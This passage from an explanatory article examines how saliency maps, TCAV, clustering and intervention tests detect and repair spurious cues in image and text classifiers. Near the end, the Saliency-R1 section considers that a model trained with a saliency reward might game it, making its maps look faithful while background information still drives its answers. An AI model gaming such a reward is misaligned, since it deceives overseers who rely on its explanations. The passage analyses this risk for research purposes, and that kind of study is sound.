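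An engineer with only one network could not use the difference anyway, because they would have no normal network to compare it with. Even if a map looked unusual, it might not suggest a tag. So the researchers' conclusion may be right for the tag, but for reasons that the similarity values do not measure.

The measure also covers an especially difficult case, in which an engineer sees only images without the cue. The people who discovered the horse tag had not suspected it either, but they had pictures that contained it. An engineer who checks training images of the pre-puberty class would see the hospital tag in them, and the known-cue results are more relevant to those images. More images can solve the problem of having none that contain the cue, but not the problem of failing to suspect it.

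The choice of class also matters. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming that a model relies on a visible cue by using images that contain the cue and explaining the output for the class associated with it. Someone who does not suspect a particular cue does not know which class that is, so they must look at the maps for every class.

They also tested two kinds of explanation other than saliency maps. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did not detect the blur. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the fault, so the user has to think of the tag before TCAV can detect it. The second kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, and it works only if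 the user starts from an image with the cue.

### Would people reject the faulty model?

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model. Only one of the two groups received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

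| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lead people to give lower ratings to spurious networks but not to normal ones. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the spurious network, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the methods helped people detect the fault.

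Even without a warning, SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more doubtful about the spurious network. People who saw the maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The researchers mark this result as statistically significant. A rating of 3 is not a rejection, but an undecided engineer can still run a test.

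Medians on a five-point scale are crude, however, and some of these are odd. People who had the warning and saw only predictions rated the spurious network higher than the normal one. The warning also made no difference to the medians for SmoothGrad, although knowing what to look for should make the fault easier to find.

### Traces that a person cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They argue that the similarity values are hard to interpret, and propose testing instead whether a map contains any information about the fault. They train a second classifier to predict from a single map whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from networks not used in its training, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

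The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{maps of normal networks},\ \text{maps of spurious networks})$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups of maps have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of this ideal, so the researchers report accuracy.

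For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, used 70 of each to train the second classifier, and kept the other 30 of each for the final test. This adds the comparison that was missing before. Because the classifier is trained on many normal networks, it has to find differences that random seeds alone don't explain.

They first compared the measures on invented maps, some ideal and others pure noise, for a simple task with a stripe as the cue. The unknown-cue similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it hardly distinguished the two. The new score was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the noise.

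This is a serious objection to SSIM, but it may not apply directly to the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, not 0.996. The most likely explanation is that the two teams scaled their maps differently. The small constant in SSIM is commonly 0.0009 for images with values from 0 to 1. For two unrelated maps that each have a variance of 0.01, the main factor in SSIM is $0.0009/(0.02 + 0.0009)$, or about 0.04. If each variance is only 0.000002, the same factor is about 0.996, because the constant is much larger than the variances. Labels such as "weak" and "high" therefore mean little unless we know how the researchers scaled the maps.

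Cardozo and colleagues then tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes). The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The last two columns of the table are for images without the cue.

| Images and cue | All images | No cue, from the cue's class | No cue, from other classes |
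|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The maps contained information about the fault even when the cue was absent and the image belonged to an unrelated class. For 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost always right, so a weak similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks can reflect a real and consistent difference.

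Cardozo and colleagues say, however, that the 3dshapes maps for unrelated classes show no obvious sign of the fault that a human could recognise. The invented ideal maps scored only 0.492 on such images, because a map that marks exactly what a network uses looks the same for both networks when the cue plays no part. The real maps scored higher because they also contained traces of how training had gone. A high score can therefore come from something that no reader of the map would see or be able to interpret.

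The second classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled maps of 70 networks with the same cue that it later had to detect. Nobody has this advantage with an unknown fault, because an engineer must already know about a cue, such as a corner square, to train networks with it. To find unsuspected faults, the classifier would have to learn from some cues and recognise others. The paper's subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations, but its experiments support a narrower claim, that the maps contain enough information for a classifier to detect a cue it was trained on.

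### Small tags and thin lines in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included LIME and SHAP, which the 2022 hand X-ray study had left out. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three cues in the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting cover over the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images.

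The cue was as common in the test images as in the training images, as it would be if a hospital split its own data into training and test sets. Test scores rose as the cue became more common, and were almost perfect at 100%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have preferred the networks with the worst fault.

The researchers' main measure is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the map's top 10%. A random map would average 0.1. A cue that covered 20% of the image could never score above 0.5, so the measure suits small cues better than large ones. The researchers also correlated the maps of the same X-ray with and without the cue. If the cue changed the prediction, the two maps should differ.

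SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods. It was extremely good at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines. The researchers suggest that this is because a tag is small enough to fit inside one of SHAP's patches. SHAP's success with tags is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the theorem concerns small changes to a feature and a tag is either present or absent.

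Guided backpropagation had similar scores whether or not the training images had contained the cue. This agrees with its many false alarms on the hand X-rays. It also shows why the method's high value for known cues there was misleading, since a method that marks every tag will also mark the ones the model relies on.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". But they scored only images for which adding or removing the cue reversed the prediction, and they had to know where the cue was. Their results therefore show how well a map highlights a cue that certainly matters, but give little evidence of how often an engineer would suspect a sound network. Their choice of images also conflicts with their standard for networks trained without the cue, which is that a good map should not highlight it. If adding the cue reverses such a network's prediction,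 the cue mattered in that case, and a faithful map should highlight it.

No users took part in the study. The researchers call experiments with people the ultimate test of such methods but leave them to future work.

Attri-Net, which is not a post-hoc method, had the best overall balance. It first produces a map for each disease and then predicts from a simple weighted sum of these maps, so the maps are part of the computation. In one difficult example with bright lines, only its map showed the lines in a form a person could recognise.

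A later paper on the same network, *Attri-Net* (2024), describes a summary image for each disease, which does not depend on choosing an X-ray that contains the cue. The researchers had stamped the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays that were positive for an enlarged heart, and the text was clearly legible in the summary for that condition. It was also faintly visible in the summary for edema, although they had not used the stamp to mark edema. They attribute this to a correlation between the two diseases. The trace in the edema summary is closer to an unsuspected discovery than anything in the other experiments, although the researchers already knew the text.

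### Sorting hundreds of maps at once

Software can also summarise the maps of an ordinary network. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is the method that led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding at the edges of the aeroplane pictures. It starts with a saliency map $h_i$ for every image and computes the similarity of each pair, for instance as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

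where $\sigma$ determines how quickly the similarity falls as two maps differ more. The software typically keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours, and then looks for groups with many strong links inside them and few to the rest. Each group may correspond to a different way in which the network reaches its answer. The engineer examines a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

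Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits. Half the zeros were red and all other digits were white, so a network could recognise a zero by its colour or by its shape. The maps for the zeros fell into two clear groups, one for each strategy.

This is a favourable case, since the cue is simple and the two groups are equal in size. The researchers made the task harder by using 1,000 images per dataset, 800 of them for training, with a cue that agreed with the label 98% of the time, so each of the two combinations of cue and label that break the pattern had only eight training images. The cues included the opacity of a watermark on portraits, the colouring typical of one hospital's tissue images, and a person's gender in a task about hair colour. In a medical dataset of follicles labelled by maturity, size was a naturally occurring misleading cue.

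They report that SpRAy struggled with complex cues and with severe imbalance. Gender is a complex cue because a network can recognise it from many smaller features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the maps do not separate neatly. When the imbalance is severe, nearly every image has the cue that goes with its label, so the network may use the same shortcut nearly everywhere, and the few exceptions can go unnoticed in a larger group.

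SpRAy has one advantage for cues without a clear location, such as a colour cast or a background texture. These cues are often easier to separate in a network's deeper layers, and software can group attributions from those layers even though a person could not read them as a heat map. Somebody still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Delzer and Bender knew which cue each dataset contained, because they needed the groups as labels for methods that repair a network. An engineer with no suspicion would have to recognise the cue from the images alone.

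## How can a suspicious map be turned into a tested finding?

Suppose an engineer is checking an object detector that counts sheep on farms, and several of its saliency maps highlight the grass. The maps help the engineer decide what to change, but they may be misleading. The engineer can find out whether the detector relies on the grass by changing the grass and running the detector again.

### How much of the heat is outside the sheep?

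The engineer makes maps for several hundred photographs rather than relying on the few maps that looked odd. The photographs should include missed sheep and false alarms, but also confident, correct detections, because a detector that relies on grass will be confidently right in most meadows.

For each map, the engineer then calculates the share of the heat that falls inside the sheep's box, using only positive scores $H_i$:

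$$\text{heat share} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{box}} H_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} H_i}$$

This number means little until the engineer compares it with the box's share of the image. On average, the boxes cover 30% of the photograph and hold 20% of the heat. An evenly coloured map would have 30% of its heat in the box, so the heat in these maps is more concentrated in the background. By the ratio from the horse study, the average pixel outside the box has about 1.7 times as much heat as one inside it. If the boxes covered only 5% of the photograph, the same 20% would mean that the heat was strongly concentrated on the sheep.

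Maps from D-RISE need an adjustment first, because the method gives even irrelevant regions a high value. In the earlier three-region example, it gave the animal 3.8, the grass 4.0 and the sky 2.9. If the regions are equal in size, the animal has 36% of the heat and 33% of the area, so the heat looks evenly spread. Subtracting the sky's 2.9 from every region raises the animal's share to 45%.

Comparing classes also helps. If the same detector's maps for cows have 55% of their heat inside boxes of similar size, the saliency method is less likely to be causing the low share for sheep.

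### What do the suspicious maps have in common?

A low heat share does not show which part of the background is responsible. SpRAy, which groups similar maps, may help if the heat tends to fall in the same place, such as along the bottom of the picture. But Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy groups maps mainly by position. A watermark that appears in different corners would probably end up in several groups.

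Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, groups the heat by what it falls on. A second program divides each photograph into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". If $A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside segment $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the segment, its average score is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

The software ranks the segments in each photograph by the absolute value of this average, then averages the ranks over all photographs. This produces a single list for the whole class, so nobody has to look through hundreds of maps.

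Hinns and Martens tested the method on classifiers that distinguish horses from zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra training photographs and ranked it among 12 segments, where 1 is the most influential.

| Zebra training photographs with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

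The first row is an important control because the test photographs contained watermarks in every case. The watermark's low rank at 0% shows that the maps did not simply highlight any printed text. The method missed the watermark at 10% but ranked it second, behind the eyes, at 15%.

The problem showed up in accuracy only later. At 25%, the classifier was just 3.6 percentage points more accurate on the test set with watermarks than on the one without. But this was a mild test, because a zebra without a watermark still has stripes, and the marked test set evidently had watermarks only on zebras, since a classifier that used only the watermark scored 100% on it. Pasting the watermark onto horses would have shown whether it could cause a wrong answer.

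Hinns and Martens also told the segmentation program to look for watermarks, which an engineer would do only if they already suspected them. The program can choose segments without this instruction, but it may then miss the cue or label it unhelpfully.

### Changing the photographs

In the sheep detector's table, "grass" ranks first. The engineer can now write down a testable hypothesis that the detector finds sheep less often when they are not on grass, and that it sometimes reports a sheep where there is only grass. They also decide in advance what counts as a detection, such as any box marked "sheep" with a confidence above 0.5.

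The engineer then edits 200 photographs for each test. The table gives the percentage in which the detector reports a sheep. It includes one set of results that would confirm the suspicion and another that would show that the maps are misleading.

| Photographs | Suspicion confirmed | Maps misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep in their original meadow | 95 | 95 |
| The same sheep pasted into another meadow | 92 | 92 |
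| The same sheep pasted onto sand | 40 | 91 |
| Meadow with the sheep removed | 45 | 1 |
| Sand with the sheep removed | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs pasted onto sand | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs pasted onto grass | 30 | 2 |

The second meadow is a control for cutting and pasting the sheep, which leaves visible edges that might themselves lower the detection rate. Pasting lowers the rate by 3 points, so the change from grass to sand accounts for 52 of the 55 points lost. With 200 photographs of each kind, the uncertainty in the 52-point difference is about 8 points either way. The sand with the sheep removed is a control for false alarms, and it shows that the detector does not report a sheep because of the traces left by removing one.

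If the suspected cue is small, such as an ear tag, the control should be an irrelevant edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture, like the random patches in the chest X-ray study.

Images of dogs on grass can be used to test whether the grass makes the detector report a sheep in an image of another class. The spurious score is a similar test for a planted cue.

The detector might instead miss these sheep because pale wool is harder to see on pale sand. To test this, the engineer should also paste them onto dark soil or a road. If the detection rate recovers there, the hypothesis about grass was wrong, although the detector still has a problem on beaches.

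The results could also be mixed. Suppose the detector finds 91% of the sheep on sand but reports a sheep in 45% of the empty meadows. Either cue is then enough, as in the detector with the score $\max(a, g)$. An engineer who tested only sheep on sand would have wrongly cleared it. If the detector instead finds 40% of the sheep on sand but almost never reports one in an empty meadow, the animal is necessary for a detection and the grass only adds support.

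In the last column of the table, the maps are misleading about whether grass changes the detector's answer, but they could still reflect a small drop in confidence on sand, say from 0.97 to 0.93.

### When is the map unnecessary?

An engineer who already suspected the grass could have started with the edited photographs, and no saliency map would have changed the conclusion. In general, complete and linear attribution scores can't be used to determine how a model responds to a change in its input, but running the model on the changed input measures the response directly. A buyer with a specific requirement can also test the model directly. For example, a farmer whose sheep graze on a beach could run it on photographs of sheep on that beach to check whether it recognizes them, even if the saliency maps looked perfect.

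Maps are more useful when nobody knows what to test. A farm photograph may contain many possible cues, such as a fence, a shadow, a feeding trough or a date stamp. Testing 12 of them separately, with 200 photographs each, would take 2,400 edited photographs. Testing every pair would take another 66 sets, and the real cue might not be among the 12. If the map mainly highlights the date stamp, the engineer can test that first.

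For cues without a location, such as brightness or blur, it is better to start by testing the model directly. The engineer can darken every photograph slightly and count the detections again, which takes a few lines of code.

Editing can also be impractical, since a patient's position in an X-ray is harder to change than a date stamp. The best substitute is then to compare unedited pictures with and without the suspected feature, though these may differ in other ways too. Sheep photographed on beaches, for example, may differ from sheep in meadows in breed, distance and light as well as background.

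### Removing patches

Some recent methods build the intervention into the search for cues. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, leave patches out of a vision transformer's input instead of replacing them. They remove each of the 196 patches in turn and record the drop in the probability of the correct class:

$$\Delta_k = p(\text{all patches}) - p(\text{all patches except } k)$$

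This takes 197 runs for each image and produces an occlusion map without a grey square. They then divide the largest drop outside the object's box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch is in the background. A second ratio compares the average drops.

They applied this to three models with the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the ratio of the largest drops averaged 0.64 for a model trained with labels, 0.68 for one first trained to fill in missing parts of images, and 0.35 for DINO, which had also learned from images without labels. Models with the same architecture can therefore differ considerably in how much they use the background.

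Photographs that at least one model misclassified had higher ratios of the largest drops, for example 0.94 for the model trained with labels. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that errors often come from spurious features. Their other measure, the ratio of average drops, gives less support, because for the same model it was slightly lower for these photographs (0.51) than for the correctly classified ones (0.54).

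High ratios also need checking. Among the correctly classified photographs, the classes with the highest ratios were "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar". A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, and the table around it is reasonable context. Small objects can also get high ratios by chance. If 10 patches are inside the box and 186 are outside, the largest of the 186 drops will often exceed the largest of the 10. In other photographs the box was wrong. One box marked only a few plants in a whole field of rapeseed.

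A low ratio can be misleading too. If grass fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the model's output may hardly change even if it depends entirely on the grass. The engineer in the sheep case avoided this problem by replacing all the grass at once.

Kang and colleagues found that removing the 20 highest-scoring patches reduced the first model's confidence by 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the 20 that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This result favours their method, but they had chosen their patches using almost the same measure as the test. They acknowledge that they have not checked their ratios against known spurious cues.

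### Removing phrases

A text classifier can also rely on superficial cues. One common task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, probably because the people who wrote the contradictions often used it. A model could learn to predict "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

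*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model instead of a saliency map to suggest such cues. The language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suggestion as a small rule that a computer can check, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". UNMASK then keeps the rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

It then looks at examples in which the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the model gives that wrong label more often than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to an intervention test. A language model rewrites the text to remove the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and a different language model checks the rewriting. For each pair of texts, the software measures

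$$\Delta p = p(\text{cue's label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{cue's label} \mid \text{original text})$$

The cue passes if the average is clearly negative.

Of ten cues from MNLI, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar language model with more thorough training. One cue failed for both models. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model relied on this combination. A strong pattern in the training data is therefore a reason to test a model, but it does not show that the model has learned it.

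When a classifier judges opinions of films and products, a sound test should reject words like "wonderful", because the classifier is supposed to read them. None of the 13 cues tested on two collections of reviews passed. Since the rewriting had to preserve the opinion, this shows only that the model did not depend on the exact wording. The result is also a useful control for the rewriting, which changed the probabilities by less than 0.01 on average.

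Removing cues by having a language model rewrite the text is less precise than swapping a marker on an X-ray. When several cues occur in the same text, the model usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. Rewriting can also change other things. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 still had the correct label.

### Removing concepts inside the network

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) intervene inside a vision transformer instead of editing the image. They train a second network to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using a few active units at a time. Ideally, each unit corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as wheels or the colour blue. A "concept circuit" is a diagram of these units and the connections between them.

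To find spurious concepts automatically, Chen and colleagues look for units that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. This method found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, as earlier researchers had. But if nearly every sheep photograph shows grass, then "grass" is both influential and usually active, so the method would classify it as a genuine feature of sheep. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three collections to reduce this problem, but that works only if the collections don't share a bias.

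Their removal experiment uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They identified the concepts the model used for pictures with water and those it used for pictures with land. They kept the concepts found in both sets, because these presumably described the birds, and fixed each of the others at its average value.

| Concepts removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
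|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Background concepts from the circuit | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The table gives accuracy. The random removal serves as an irrelevant edit of equal size, and it rules out that any disturbance would have helped. But both columns show birds on land, where a model that had become more likely to answer "waterbird" in general might produce the same pattern. Testing landbirds on water would check for this, because such a shift would lower the model's accuracy on them.

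### Repairing the fault

If a detector relies on grass because nearly all its training sheep stood on grass, the obvious repair is to change the data. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 photographs of sheep on grass, only 40 of sheep on sand, and plenty of each background without sheep. Taking 40 photographs of each of the four combinations gives a set of 160 in which grass no longer predicts sheep. That is little data for training a whole network, but it may be enough to retrain the last layer.

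Ravuru and Srivastava used their cues to form such balanced groups automatically. One task was recognising toxic comments, where models tend to make more mistakes when a comment mentions particular groups of people. Retraining BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

The same repair failed on the sentence pairs, lowering BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Another method worked better. It trains the main model together with a small model that is given only the cues, so the main model gains less from learning them. It also gives more weight to rarer combinations of cue and label. With this method, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on overlapping words, and fell by at most 1.2 points on ordinary examples.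 RoBERTa, which started at 74.5% on HANS, gained only 4.1 points. Confirming a cue therefore does not show which repair will work, because that depends on the task.

Editing the model itself avoids most of the retraining. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) start from two versions of an image, one with the cue and one without. A layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights $W$. They change the weights so that the input $k^*$, which comes from the image with the cue, produces the output that the layer gives for the clean image:

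$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

Here $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs, which helps keep its response to them unchanged, and $\Lambda$ is the correction the software solves for.

The choice of layer matters for the repair, and Yang and colleagues make it using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, with the altered image as the baseline and the clean image as the input. The attributions in each layer then add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. They report that a single cleaned image can be enough for the repair, but making that image requires someone to have already found the cue.

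*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) takes a more manual approach, breaking a network's activity into features so that a person can edit those behind a spurious correlation. People found features in the middle layers harder to interpret than those in the early and late layers, so a person may not always know what they are editing.

### Why a better map does not prove a repair

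If new maps show that the heat has moved to the sheep after retraining, this is weak evidence that the model now relies on the sheep, because the maps can be misleading about the new model too. The evidence is even weaker if the training aimed to improve the maps.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way in *Saliency-R1*. Their model writes out its reasoning before answering questions about images. Each of the roughly 8,000 training questions came with a box marking the part of the image needed for the answer. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward was higher if the answer was correct, if the response had the right format and if a larger share of the heat was inside the box. This heat share is the same measure as in the sheep case.

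The average heat share rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and the hottest point was inside the box in 38.6% of cases, up from 24.5%. Training without the saliency reward had already raised the heat share to 25.3%. Whether 30.1% is high depends on how much of the image the boxes cover.

A model can earn this reward by using the relevant region more, or by changing its internal computation so that the map looks better while background information still affects the response indirectly. The second is possible because the map counts only the direct contributions of image patches to the words in the response. Gong and colleagues argue that the indirect contributions are minor, and their maps did well in deletion tests on an ordinary model. Those tests do not guarantee that the maps stay faithful once a model is trained with this reward.

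The answers improved, which suggests that the training changed more than the maps. On a test with questions about charts, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, but 3.2 of those 4.2 points came from an earlier training stage without the saliency reward. Stronger evidence comes from a version that received only the saliency reward, which was 0.6% less accurate than the full version on average over nine tests. However, better answers do not show which part of the image the model used.

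Adding noise to the images can directly test whether training has made the model less dependent on the background. One set of copies has noise outside the box around the relevant region, and another has noise inside it. If it has, noise outside the box should reduce the model's accuracy by less than it did before, while noise inside the box should still reduce it substantially.

The engineer can repeat the earlier tests on the sheep detector. Suppose two retrained versions both put 60% of the heat inside the box. One finds 90% of the sheep on sand and reports a sheep in 3% of the empty meadows, while the other finds 44% of the sheep on sand and reports a sheep in 41% of the empty meadows. Their maps look equally good, but only the first detector has improved much. The engineer should run these tests on new photographs, including unedited ones of sheep on real beaches, because a detector retrained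 on pasted sheep may have learned to recognise the edges left by the pasting.
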